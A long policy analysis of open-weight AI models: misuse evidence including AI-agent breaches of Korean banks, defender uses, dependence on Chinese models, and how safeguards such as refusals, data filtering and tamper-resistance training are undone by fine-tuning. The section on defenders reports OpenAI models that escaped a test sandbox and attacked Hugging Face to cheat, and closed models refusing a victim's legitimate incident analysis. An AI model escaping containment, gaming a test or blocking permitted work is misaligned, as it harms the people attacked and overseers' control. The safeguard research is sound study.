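SaferAI also found that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 in both hacking and biology. SaferAI has no model to sell, but Papadatos opposes publishing models with dangerous abilities, so the organisation isn't neutral about what the results mean. Papadatos stresses that a model slightly behind the best can still be more dangerous if its safeguards are weaker, which fits the hacking results.

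The evidence is weaker for biology. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than American models, though less often than other Chinese ones. It measured whether the model answered and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct. A confident but wrong answer would therefore count as a safeguard failure, even though it might hinder an attacker.

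Even correct answers may add little if attackers lack something other than information. Kapoor and colleagues cited two studies from early 2024 in which language models gave people no significant advantage over the internet in finding what a biological attack would require. Models have become far more capable since then, so those studies don't show that GLM-5.2 adds as little. Measuring marginal risk would take the same kind of comparison, between what people achieve with an open model and what they achieve with their best alternative. Neither SaferAI nor CAISI made that comparison. AISI's estimate of the lag in hacking can't replace it, because AISI warns against applying the estimate to other fields.

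### The South Korean bank breaches

Real attacks provide a different kind of evidence. On September 30, 2026, a series of break-ins at South Korean banks and other lenders came to light. Smalley (2026) reports in *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks* that by October 6 the attacker had exposed the personal data of at least 68,000 people at seven or more institutions. Smalley describes the breaches as the first known case of AI agents hacking the financial sector.

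*Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (Lee, 2026) names five of the institutions: Shinhan Bank, KB Kookmin Bank, Hana Bank, BNK Busan Bank and Yegaram Savings Bank. Shinhan said the breach affected about 25,000 customers and exposed their names, phone numbers, incomes and loan limits. KB Kookmin reported 119 affected customers and Hana 89. If the total of 68,000 is right, most of the victims were customers of lenders other than these three.

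In an analysis published on October 7, the American security company CrowdStrike found that the attacker had got into one bank's loan inquiry service for brokers and another bank's mobile system for employees. According to the analysis, summarised in the Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026), the attacker used ARTEX, a free Chinese program that uses a language model to test networks for weaknesses. CrowdStrike believes the model was mainly DeepSeek V4.1-Flash. In separate sessions, the attacker also used GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6 through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which can work with other companies' models.

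CrowdStrike has moderate confidence that the attacker speaks Chinese and wanted money. The attacker wrote prompts in Chinese and asked about places to sell stolen Korean data. In another session, the attacker requested a CV for a 26-year-old security researcher who had studied at a university in Guangdong, after first entering a birth date that would make the researcher 19. The police don't know whether any of this is genuine, or whether they are looking for one person or a group. Most of the internet addresses they traced served to hide the attacker's location.

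The government responded quickly. The police formed a team of 28 investigators, and President Lee Jae Myung promised staff and money to limit the damage. He said AI now let people without specialist skills hack easily. Parliament summoned the heads of the country's five largest banks to answer for their security. The chairman of the Financial Services Commission, the main regulator, admitted the response had been inadequate even in "some very basic areas".

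Applying the six steps shows that the case is weaker evidence about open models than it first seems. The threat is fairly clear, because somebody stole customer data, probably to sell it. But criminals stole such data long before language models existed, and they already had automated tools for finding weaknesses. The regulator's admission suggests that existing defences on some of the banks' systems were weak, so a less capable AI tool, or a patient human, might have broken in.

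Whether openness added anything depends on details that investigators haven't made public. Three parts of the attack involved something open, and each could have contributed in a different way:

- DeepSeek publishes its models' weights but also sells access to them online. If the attacker ran V4.1-Flash on a private machine, openness kept the attack out of any provider's sight. If the attacker simply paid DeepSeek for access, a closed DeepSeek model would have served just as well. A third possibility is a hosting company with lax rules, which could offer the model only because its weights were public.
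- Z.ai had published GLM-5.3 only about a month earlier, but the attacker used it as a supplement. V4.1-Flash, which did most of the work, belongs to DeepSeek's cheaper line. The arrival of the most capable open model for hacking was therefore probably not what made the attack possible.
- ARTEX is open-source software. Withholding the weights of every language model would not have removed it, and it might have worked with a closed model.

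The attacker also used Grok 4.6, a closed model from xAI, so at least some of the work didn't require an open model. But if Grok refused the most harmful requests and the attacker then turned to DeepSeek, openness made a large difference. Only the attacker's full records could show whether that happened. The Korea Times writes that the attacker asked Claude about markets for stolen data, but other models were running inside Claude Code, so it isn't certain which one answered.

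CrowdStrike sells protection against such attacks, which gives it a reason to emphasise new threats, but it was careful about saying who was responsible. The breaches overturn a 2024 observation by Kapoor and colleagues, who knew of no case where criminals had successfully used open models to find flaws automatically. But the breaches don't yet show how much less would have been stolen without open models.

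Some of the worst AI break-ins of 2026 involved closed models. Smalley notes that OpenAI's own agents hacked Hugging Face and the Australian Medicare database, which holds data on most of the country's citizens. A comparison that treats closed models as harmless would exaggerate the harm that open ones add.

### What defenders gained

The Hugging Face break-in also produced the best-known example of an open model helping a defender. In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a hacking test escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face to cheat on the test. Hugging Face needed to find out quickly what the models had done. It had a log of more than 17,000 events, many of them real attack commands.

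Hugging Face first tried to analyze an attack against it with leading closed models, but their safeguards blocked this because the providers couldn't tell a victim studying an attack from someone planning one. It then ran GLM-5.2 on its own hardware. According to the company's account, quoted in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026), the model helped it reconstruct the order of events, identify the passwords and keys the attackers had touched, and separate real damage from distractions. The company said the work took hours instead of the usual days, and that no sensitive data left the company.

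The time saved is Hugging Face's own estimate, and its business depends on open models. But there is little reason to doubt that an open model was available at once, that it didn't refuse, and that the victim could give it confidential evidence. GLM-5.2 was useful because it handles attack code, which counts against it in SaferAI's and CAISI's tests.

Like the harm, though, the benefit should be measured against the best alternative. Without GLM-5.2, Hugging Face's staff could have done the work by hand over several days, used an older open model or asked a closed provider for special access. Access programmes such as OpenAI's Daybreak could remove much of the advantage for teams that providers have already approved, but an open model would still let those teams keep the evidence in-house.

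Defenders can also use open models to find software flaws before attackers do. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) reports Z.ai's claim that it used GLM-5.3 to discover 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects, 1,097 of them of medium or high severity. Some were about 40 years old. Z.ai has a product to promote, and its figure counts discoveries rather than repairs. Someone still has to fix each flaw, and users have to install the fix. Epoch AI's work on Firefox suggests that the period between those two steps is becoming more dangerous.

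Z.ai made these discoveries before it published the weights, and Axios reports that the company gave selected security partners access to the model in controlled environments. That part of the benefit didn't require open release. Publication let everyone else, including attackers, search code with the model.

### Evidence that could settle the balance

Better records of actual attacks would help most. For each serious case, investigators would need to know which models the attacker used, whose computers they ran on, and whether the attacker had changed them. They would also need to know whether the attacker had tried a closed model first, and what happened. In the Korean case, xAI may have records of the Grok sessions, and DeepSeek would have some if the attacker used its online service. If neither a provider nor a hosting company has any record of the DeepSeek model's use, that would suggest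 the attacker ran it privately.

Counting attacks before and after a release is a weaker way to measure added harm than looking for attacks that only the new model made possible, such as those that use exploits beyond the ability of earlier open models. If break-ins doubled in the month after Z.ai published GLM-5.3, the cause could be GLM-5.3, a new closed model, a popular program such as ARTEX or better reporting.

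Controlled trials can isolate the effect of openness. Researchers could randomly divide volunteers into two groups and ask them to attack a simulated network. Both groups would have the internet, ordinary tools and closed models with their safeguards on, and one group would also have an open model. The difference in their success rates would estimate how much the open model helps people with the volunteers' level of skill. Repeating the trial with defenders on the network would show how much of that advantage remains.

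Such trials must be large if the effect is small. In the invented example at the start, 26% of attackers succeeded without the new open model and 30% with it. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual standard of statistical significance, researchers would need about 2,000 people in each group. Detecting a rise from 20% to 30% would take about 300 in each group. A small trial that finds no effect therefore can't rule out an effect that would matter across thousands of attackers.

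To estimate how much open models help defenders, researchers could measure how often closed models refuse legitimate security work, how long it takes to get special access, and how many flaws found with open models get repaired. They could also compare how quickly similar organisations with and without access to an open model contain a simulated attack.

The balance may still differ between sectors, because a large software company can distribute a fix within days, while a hospital usually can't react that fast. An average over all organisations would hide this difference, so researchers need to report the results for each sector separately.

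Researchers should not wait for records of biological attacks before measuring how much harm open release adds. Trials would have to use harmless substitutes for dangerous organisms. They would also have to measure how far people with little training get through the laboratory work, with and without an open model whose safeguards researchers have removed. Such trials are slow and expensive, and new models may appear before a trial is finished.

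## Whether open models deliver independence

Supporters of open models accept some extra misuse partly because they expect independence in return. How much independence they get depends on what a supplier or a government could still take away. A hospital can keep using and adapting a model it has downloaded, but it still needs chips, people to maintain the system and, eventually, a better model.

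### What the weights secure

| What an AI service needs | Who controls it | What having the weights changes |
|---|---|---|
| The current model | Anyone with a copy | The developer can't withdraw it, see the user's data or prevent changes |
| Chips | Mainly Nvidia, its Taiwanese manufacturers and the US government, which licenses exports; Huawei is the main Chinese alternative | Nothing |
| Cloud capacity | Mostly large American and Chinese companies | The user can move the same model to another host |
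| Skilled staff | The employers and countries that train and keep them | The user needs more of them than a customer of a closed service does |
| Training data | The original developer | The user can add examples but can't rebuild the model |
| The next version | The developer and its government | Nothing |

An open model does little by itself to make a country independent, as Malaysia found in 2025. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) describes how the government announced a "sovereign" AI system that ran DeepSeek's model on Huawei chips, then retracted the announcement within a day under American pressure. Nobody could take the model away, but the choice of chips drew Malaysia into a dispute between the United States and China. In January 2025, the United States had also capped how much AI computing power much of the developing world could buy, but it dropped the rule by May.

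Chinese developers also depend on others for chips. An earlier report by the House Select Committee on China found that the United States and its allies still control the main chokepoints, and that Chinese companies rely on foreign cloud computing because China can't make enough advanced chips. After releasing Kimi K3 in July 2026, Moonshot AI stopped accepting new users because it lacked computing power, according to *China's AI firms are winning global attention but not the profit race* (2026). Customers who want to run such a model themselves also have to find enough computing power, and Webster estimates that the most capable open models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity.

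Governments and companies treat skilled staff as a strategic resource. Huawei has promised to train 150,000 people in sub-Saharan Africa and 300,000 in Pakistan. Sharma points out that American companies run similar programmes, and that each programme teaches people to use its sponsor's products. China now requires top AI specialists at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek to get official approval before travelling abroad, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026).

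Sharma considers the next version the most important layer, because a country that wants to keep up has to return to whoever supplies it.

### What the House committees found

The US House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China published a joint report, *Beijing's AI Playbook*, on November 20, 2026, after a seven-month investigation of Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere.

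Airbnb told the committees that it runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that one model handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and that another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. Semafor's *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI* reports that Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, had earlier called Qwen "fast and cheap".

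DoorDash told the committees that it had tried models from six or more Chinese developers. It had put 25 families of these models into use, spending at least $5,000 on computing and operation for each. It estimated that replacing one model, which was embedded in a larger system, could take up to six months, but it could switch away from most of its other uses almost immediately.

Airbnb and DoorDash both said they had not paid the Chinese developers and had no commercial agreements with them. The committees accept that running the models in the United States greatly reduces the risk of sending users' data to China.

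Anysphere built Composer 2, the main in-house model for its popular programming tool Cursor, on a base model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The public learned this only after an independent developer identified the base model, so Cursor's customers had been relying on a Chinese model without knowing it.

These findings are stronger evidence of use than of dependence. The committees chose the three companies as illustrations, not as a representative sample. DoorDash's 25 model families could have cost as little as $125,000 in total. Dependence is also hard to measure because, without payments, nobody can use spending to estimate how widely American companies use Chinese models. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) also reports that, by the committees' count, Chinese models made up 41% of the past year's downloads on the leading hub, but download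 counts are a poor measure of use.

The effect of the six months DoorDash would need to switch models depends on why it has to switch. If the Chinese developer stopped releasing new models, DoorDash could keep using its copy while it prepared a replacement. If a closed provider cut off access without notice, as happened in June 2026, a customer in the same position could be without a working system for six months. DoorDash would face a similar gap with its Chinese model only if the US government ordered it to stop using the model immediately.

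### Whether China means to create dependence

The committees think the low price is meant to make American companies dependent on Chinese models. The House Select Committee on China's press release for their report is titled *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026). In the report's foreword, the two Republican chairmen compare the models to Huawei and ZTE network equipment, which small American carriers bought because it was cheap and worked well. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove that equipment.

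As evidence of intent, the chairmen cite a call by China's State Council, its cabinet, for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and researchers at a state academy who described combining cheap technology exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". The chairmen add that Chinese developers bear heavy losses with the help of state investors and subsidised computing power, and that some have begun charging large users. Smalley's *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026) quotes Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, who agrees that China is using state policy and capital to kill off competition.

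Chinese state media reject the charge. Global Times' *US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash* (2026) quoted Chinese industry experts who called the inquiry politically driven and warned that it would raise costs for American companies and consumers. A month later, Global Times' *US cloud giants in talks to host China's Kimi K3* (2026) presented the talks as evidence that Washington's account didn't match the market. Global Times speaks for the Chinese government, but the point about costs is plausible, since companies choose these models largely for their price. Still, it doesn't answer the charge, because companies can come to depend on a product they chose for its low price.

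In their July letter to DoorDash, published by the House Select Committee on China, the chairmen concede that companies may choose Chinese models to avoid relying on "a small number of proprietary model providers". Some of the companies they describe as dependent on China are therefore trying to rely less on American providers.

A stronger reply is that Chinese companies have their own reasons to publish. *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, 2026) lists five possible explanations: the models are cheap to train, openness brings China prestige, free models reduce what American rivals can charge, the Chinese economy can absorb the cost, and free models help sell cloud services. Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, has publicly given the last reason. The company's cloud revenue grew by 34% in the year to September 2025, partly because developers ran free Qwen models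 on its paid servers. In 2024, when Moonshot still kept its models closed, its founder, Yang Zhilin, said that a company with the leading model would be irrational to give it away, and that companies that were behind might do so to cause disruption.

Webster suggests another motive, that companies short of chips let outsiders run their models because they can't serve everyone themselves. Kotasthane and colleagues think this explains little, because Alibaba has more chips than any other Chinese company and has published the most models. They may be right about Alibaba, but Moonshot's decision to turn users away suggests the shortage matters for start-ups.

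Evidence is mixed on whether the Chinese state funds open models. Kotasthane and colleagues report that Chinese provinces give vouchers covering 20% to 50% of the cloud costs of training a model. Stanford HAI concludes that government support contributed substantially to the success of Chinese open models but was not the only cause. But ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Companies Are Going Closed Source*, from April 2026, found that officials praised open source without providing the money to sustain it. Training vouchers help a company whether or not it releases the model openly, so they are weak evidence that Beijing is paying for openness.

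Most likely, Chinese companies began publishing models for commercial reasons and the government later saw a political advantage in it. Some Chinese researchers and officials clearly want foreigners to depend on Chinese technology, but that doesn't show there was a plan to make foreign users dependent and then exploit that dependence. The companies' need for revenue would explain the new charges just as well.

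Most users have not become dependent yet. Sharma, who takes the comparison with Huawei seriously, calls today's dependence "shallow", because a ministry that can retrain its system on an American model next quarter has not committed to a supplier. Kotasthane and colleagues agree that lock-in is at an early stage. Customers would be locked in if switching meant rewriting software, retraining adapted models and moving to new servers at such cost that they would stay even if the free models ended. This can happen, as with DoorDash's one difficult model, but the company's easier cases show that it usually hasn't.

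### When the supply of new models narrows

Releasing models openly is expensive for companies that need to earn money from them. ChinaTalk reported that in one week in spring 2026, Alibaba launched two Qwen models only as paid services and Z.ai announced a closed version of GLM-5. It attributed these decisions to a shortage of investment. For example, Gulf investors had put about $15 billion into Anthropic and OpenAI, but only about $100 million into Z.ai and its Chinese rival MiniMax.

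The retreat was partial. The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all* reported in July that only Alibaba had stepped back from publishing its flagship model, keeping Qwen3.7 closed. It also reported that, according to Moonshot staff, the company's researchers wanted openness while its marketing team wanted the higher revenue of closed models.

Alibaba attached a condition when it returned to open release with Qwen3.8. 虎嗅网's *开源模型们不想让所有人都免费使用了* (2026) compares the new terms that Chinese developers have set for large commercial users. Anyone may still download Moonshot's Kimi K3 and use it inside their own business. But a company that sells access to AI models needs a separate agreement with Moonshot if its total revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeds $20 million in any twelve months. Because the threshold counts total revenue, a cloud company with billions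 in revenue must negotiate before its first sale of access to Kimi K3, while a start-up that earns $19 million from hosting the model needs no agreement.

Other companies have chosen different terms. Alibaba limits commercial use of its largest Qwen3.8 model but publishes a 27-billion-weight version under a permissive licence. MiniMax replaced its ban on commercial use with a $20 million threshold. DeepSeek kept V4-Pro under the permissive MIT licence and instead raised the peak-hour price of its own online service by 350%. If these terms matched Moonshot's, they would not affect Airbnb's or DoorDash's internal use, but they could determine which hosts offer the best models.

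Beijing could narrow the supply much further. In mid-2026, the Commerce Ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to China's most capable models, closed and open, though Quartz (2026) stressed that no timeline was set and that measures might not follow. Webster infers from the releases so far that officials haven't considered the risks of releasing models unacceptable. Fedasiuk (2026), in *The Looming Closure of China’s AI Frontier*, expects the most powerful models to stop being freely downloadable. The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) interprets Beijing's October draft export controls as a sign that it could stop the supply, not that it is doing so.

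Kotasthane and colleagues predict that Beijing will impose limits gradually from late 2028. It might, for example, delay foreign downloads by six months or require commercial licences for models above a certain size. They argue that restriction would be rational only once three conditions hold: only a handful of Chinese developers remain, so Beijing can coordinate them; foreign customers are locked in to Chinese cloud services; and other countries' open models already keep American prices down. A government worried about cyberattacks might act sooner, even at a commercial cost.

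The damage from a Chinese embargo on open models would depend on how fast other developers replaced them. If American or European developers matched the missing models within a few months, Beijing would lose influence and gain little. If they took 12 to 18 months, it would have real bargaining power, especially over poorer countries. If Chinese open models usually trail the best closed ones by four months, a six-month embargo would leave foreign users about ten months behind, unless another developer published something better.

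### How fast a frozen copy loses value

A downloaded model that nobody updates keeps all its abilities but loses value relative to newer models. According to Fortune (2026), DeepSeek V4 roughly matched closed models from February and March 2026. An organisation still using it in December therefore had roughly the abilities that closed models had offered nine or ten months earlier.

Individual models can lose their lead faster than that. Moonshot presented Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, fourteen weeks later. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reported that the new model scored above even OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a widely used general index, and that Moonshot had promised to publish the model's weights on November 4.

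Moonshot made K3.1 Pro by training K3 further, as Z.ai had done with GLM-5.2 to make the much stronger GLM-5.3. Anyone with the older weights could in principle have attempted these improvements, but they would have needed training data, chips and specialists comparable to the developer's, none of which come with a download.

How much a company loses by keeping the same model depends on the job. Airbnb's summaries of support calls would be as good next year as they are now, and the company could add new policies by putting them in the prompt or fine-tuning the model. A programming company with competitors would lose more. If its model completes 60 of every 100 tasks and a rival's newer model completes 80, its engineers have twice as many tasks left to do by hand as the rival's engineers do.

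Relying on an older model is riskiest for security teams, because attackers can use the newer one. A bank that relied on GLM-5.2 to find flaws in its own systems would have been at a disadvantage within months against criminals using GLM-5.3.

A downloaded model is therefore most valuable to a government as a backup. It can keep a tax office or hospital working through a cut-off that lasts months, but a country that relies on it for years will fall behind its competitors.

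### Where market power moves

Open models have clearly reduced dependence on a few closed developers. Kotasthane and colleagues cite a study by OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models, which found that Chinese open models' share of use rose from 1.2% in late 2024 to nearly 30% in late 2025. OpenRouter's customers are probably more willing to switch than most, so the share elsewhere may be lower. DoorDash also mixes suppliers. Quartz (2026) reported that the company gave lower-level work to Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, and that its research laboratory rated both this model and Anthropic's Fable 5 above the Anthropic models it had used before.

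But few companies can afford to supply open models at this level. Kotasthane and colleagues cite an estimate that training a leading one costs about $200 million. China had 820 registered language models by early 2026, but its market is now consolidating around a handful of companies. Users may end up choosing among five free suppliers instead of three expensive ones, which would be an improvement, but they would still depend on the decisions of a few companies.

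Most users will also rent computers to run an open model, so some of the money they save on the model goes to hosting companies. Amazon, Microsoft and Google now offer models from many developers on their clouds. 中国新闻周刊's *杨植麟，要跟美国巨头“算账* (2026) explains that a customer can easily switch models within one of these clouds and so has little reason to move its data elsewhere. The cloud company keeps selling the customer storage, databases, networking and security, whichever model the customer uses.

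Moonshot is negotiating with the same three companies and wants up to 30% of the revenue from hosting Kimi K3. If a customer spends $100 on the model and the host's computing costs are $60, a 30% share would be $30 if calculated on the full price, but only $12 if calculated on what remains after costs. An investor told 中国新闻周刊 that 30% was probably an opening bid and that the outcome would depend on which side needed the other more.

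A host has limited power over an open model because another host can offer the same weights. A customer who keeps its data and software portable can leave when the price rises. Moonshot's new terms could reduce this competition if only a few large clouds reach agreements, but small hosts would remain free to compete. 虎嗅网 reports that SiliconFlow, China's largest independent seller of model output, had revenue of about $7.7 million in 2025, well below the thresholds in Moonshot's terms.

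Chip makers are harder to replace. Every organisation that runs its own model needs processors, and many will use them less efficiently than a large provider serving thousands of customers. Nvidia therefore gains from projects intended to deliver independence, and Sharma notes that its "sovereign AI" deals with governments make them more dependent on Nvidia.

Chinese models could eventually weaken that position. In 2025 DeepSeek released a model in a data format designed for the next generation of Chinese chips, and eight Chinese chip makers had its latest model running on the day it came out in spring 2026. This would give buyers a second source of hardware, though for now Huawei's chips run trained models at only about 60% of the speed of Nvidia's H100, an older chip. It could also tie Chinese models more closely to Chinese chips, but that tie is still weak, because Sharma says moving a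 Chinese model to American chips takes only days.

Open models shift power more than they eliminate it. They reduce what developers can charge for a model, leave large cloud providers in a strong position that competitors can still challenge, and increase demand for chips that very few companies can make.

### Tests of dependence

DoorDash's figure of six months is only an estimate. Companies and governments could measure how hard it is to switch by moving an important service to a different model family for a week, much as they already practise for power cuts. They would record how much the quality fell, what the change cost and which parts failed. Repeating the exercise each year would show whether switching is becoming harder.

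While Alibaba kept Qwen3.7 closed, developers who had built on earlier Qwen models could pay for the new one, stay with an old copy or move to another open family. If most paid, that would support the committees' fear of lock-in, and if most moved, that would count against it. Alibaba and the large hosts already have usage records that could show which they chose. For national projects, Sharma suggests watching whether Southeast Asian governments continue to combine American and Chinese base models.

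Intent is harder to establish, because Chinese companies and officials would behave in much the same way under several explanations. Strong evidence of a state strategy would include records showing that Beijing made subsidies conditional on publishing weights, or a decision to withhold new models from one country during a political dispute while supplying its neighbours.

Regulators could test for market power by comparing what different hosts charge for the same open model. If a large cloud provider can raise its price well above its rivals' without losing customers, those customers are tied to the provider even though they are free to run the model elsewhere.

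## Whether safeguards can survive in a model anyone can change

The freedom to change an open model makes it useful to a hospital or a ministry, but it also lets people undo the model's safeguards. Developers have tried to make the safeguards harder to undo by keeping dangerous material out of the training data and by training models to withstand tampering. A few also alter a copy of the model themselves before release to find out what other people could make it do.

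### What refusals and filters still do

Further training can undo refusals because refusal training leaves a model's knowledge in place. Developers usually do this training late, with comparatively few examples. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier research that describes the effect of such late training as a thin "wrapper" over abilities that stay intact.

Filters attached to a model are even easier to bypass, because users can leave them off. In August 2026 Mistral released Shieldstral, a small open-weight classifier that screens text and images against rules written in plain language. Mistral says it performs as well as models seven times its size, according to The Next Web. A company that sells a homework assistant could write a rule against sexual content and have Shieldstral check every question and answer.

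Both measures still help people who want them to work. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* lists three uses for attached safeguards: preventing accidents, hindering unsophisticated misusers, and giving companies something to build into their products. Most users leave a model unchanged, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many lack the skill or incentive to remove its safeguards.

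Careless users benefit most from a separate filter. If a firm fine-tunes a model on its own documents and unknowingly weakens the refusals, the filter still works because the fine-tuning didn't touch it. The firm could also repair the model. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) proposes a patch that restores some of the safety lost in fine-tuning, without further training. The paper examines 14 small models from two families, including some that people had deliberately altered. An honest firm might well apply such a patch, but a fraudster wouldn't.

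However, misusers without technical skill can download a model that someone else has already altered. In a late 2025 talk, *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper put the number of such models on Hugging Face at about 7,000. Özcan and colleagues report that hundreds of altered versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss appeared after its release. Refusal training therefore stops people who don't look for an alternative, probably including many who would misuse a model on impulse.

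### Removing dangerous material from the training data

A model can't reveal information it never learned, so O'Brien and colleagues, from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford University, tested whether keeping dangerous information out of the training data is a longer-lasting safeguard than training a model to refuse. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion word fragments. They used unfiltered text for one model, and for others they first removed documents on subjects related to biological threats.

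Their filter had two stages. Software first searched each document for terms such as "pathogen", using a list that a language model had compiled from 24,453 documents. More than 90% of the training documents contained too few of these terms to need another check. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, then judged the rest by their content. It used an estimated 0.83% of the computing power that went into training the model, and the whole filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 processors. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed everything the word search had flagged, which was 8% to 9% of the documents and included a good deal of harmless biology.

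O'Brien and colleagues tested what the models had learned with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of biology that is related to dangerous work but harmless in itself. A model can score above chance without knowing the biology, because always choosing the longest of the four options scores 46%, while guessing should score 25%. The researchers therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a second format in which the model never sees the options side by side, and the filtered models did no better than chance in that format. Filtering did not noticeably lower their scores on unrelated subjects.

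The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing biology. Each step of fine-tuning adjusts the weights once, using a small batch of text. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps, covering about 300 million word fragments of relevant scientific text, more than ten times as much as the best safeguards the researchers had added after training could withstand. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia articles didn't give the filtered models this knowledge either, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method applied after training that scrambles a model's internal signals when it processes dangerous subjects.

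The UK AI Security Institute thinks highly of data selection, but its own researchers helped carry out this experiment, so its opinion isn't independent confirmation. But the institute also cites separate work by Anthropic, which found that filtering reduced harmful abilities and preserved useful ones.

Filtering a model's training data offers limited protection, because a user can supply the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given the relevant summary. Circuit breaking prevented this in an unaltered model, but every defence tested failed when the researchers combined fine-tuning with supplied text.

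They point out that someone who can find a dangerous paper can also read it, so a model that repeats it adds little. This argument is weaker for a model that searches the web by itself and combines what it finds. Casper and colleagues note that human experts search their own field better than outsiders do, and that the same may be true of models. If so, filtering would still hinder an attacker whose model has web access, but they knew of no direct test of this in large models.

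O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching models false information about biological threats, and this mostly failed. Adding the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores on the test instead of lowering them. The researchers suspect that the documents made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

### Why filtering worked less well for gpt-oss

OpenAI's experience shows that the effect of filtering training data depends heavily on what a developer removes. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) explains that OpenAI filtered the training data for gpt-oss with tools it had built for the earlier GPT-4o, and cut several biology datasets roughly in half. To measure the effect, the researchers compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability trained without the same cut.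 They expected o4-mini to do better at biology, but it didn't.

The simplest explanation is that a model trained on half of a large collection still learns most of what it would learn from the whole. A fact that appears in 200 papers will still appear in about 100 after the cut. O'Brien and colleagues, by contrast, tried to remove every document on the subject. The comparison is also crude, because o4-mini and gpt-oss may differ in other ways that affect their biology scores. Casper and colleagues conclude that how well filtering works depends on how developers do it, and add that developers rarely publish enough detail to compare their methods.

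The models in *Deep Ignorance* were weak for their size, and nobody knows whether larger models, which learn more from each document, need stricter filters. Filters must also work in many languages. A developer who discovers a gap in the filter only after months of training may have to start again.

Filtering works best for knowledge that comes from a small and recognisable set of documents. It has done much less to prevent toxic language or a willingness to help with crimes, because neither requires specialised facts. Casper and colleagues list hacking as an open problem, since attacking and protecting a system require overlapping knowledge. A developer could probably remove most virology from a general-purpose model and keep it useful to most customers, but removing what it knows about software flaws would make it a worse programmer. Filtering is therefore weakest against hacking, the field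 where open models have so far shown the most dangerous ability.

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes removing individual word fragments from training data instead of whole documents. This is meant to preserve more useful text, such as the rest of a medical textbook that has one risky paragraph. The paper also discusses other researchers' finding that filtering in general can make it harder to teach a model to refuse requests about a dangerous subject, because the model has seen little of that subject. This matters for honest companies, which rely more on a model's refusals than on its ignorance.

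A newer method uses the removed text. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026), a November study from the Swiss university EPFL, interrupted ordinary training at regular intervals and adjusted the weights to make some of the removed documents less probable. The study used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and measured how much medical text a filtered model needed before it could predict medical papers as well as a model trained on unfiltered data.

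| Weights in the model | Filtering whole documents | Filtering word fragments | Filtering documents, then suppressing medicine after training | Filtering documents and suppressing medicine during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million | 0.16 million | 0.17 million | 0.39 million |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.18 million | 0.17 million | 0.47 million |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 0.18 million | 0.16 million | 1.58 million |
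| 1,030 million | 0.10 million | 0.23 million | 0.15 million | 2.09 million |

The entries are numbers of word fragments of medical text. Suppression during training multiplied the amount required by 20 in the largest model and by three in the smallest, so the method may work better as models grow. It also made the models somewhat worse at biology, the nearest harmless subject. But 2.09 million fragments are only about 0.01% of the largest model's training text. Glarou and Jaggi call these amounts small, and every defence they tested eventually failed.

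Glarou and Jaggi's figure of 0.10 million for ordinary filtering is far below the 300 million that O'Brien and colleagues report, but the two studies measured different things. A model can get better at predicting medical papers just by picking up their vocabulary and style, but it has to know particular facts to pass O'Brien and colleagues' test. Glarou and Jaggi's models were also much smaller, so the unfiltered models used as the target knew less. Neither figure shows how much training would make a leading open model dangerous.

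### Training a model to resist tampering

Most developers can't afford to train a large model again with cleaner data, so researchers have looked for defences that they can add to a finished one. The usual approach is to rehearse the attack. The developer simulates tampering on a copy of the model, measures how harmful the copy becomes, and adjusts the original so that the next simulated attack achieves less. In general terms, the developer looks for weights w that make this quantity as small as possible:

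E(w) − λ × H(A(w))

E(w) is the model's error on ordinary tasks, which should be low. A(w) stands for the weights after a simulated attack, and H is the altered model's error on harmful tasks, which should stay high. The developer uses the number λ to set how much ordinary ability to give up for resistance.

The method can fail because A covers only the attacks that the developer thought to simulate, and a real attacker can choose a different one. Casper and colleagues find that each existing method trains against a narrow class of attacks. Ordinary and harmful abilities also depend on many of the same weights, so an adjustment that raises H can raise E.

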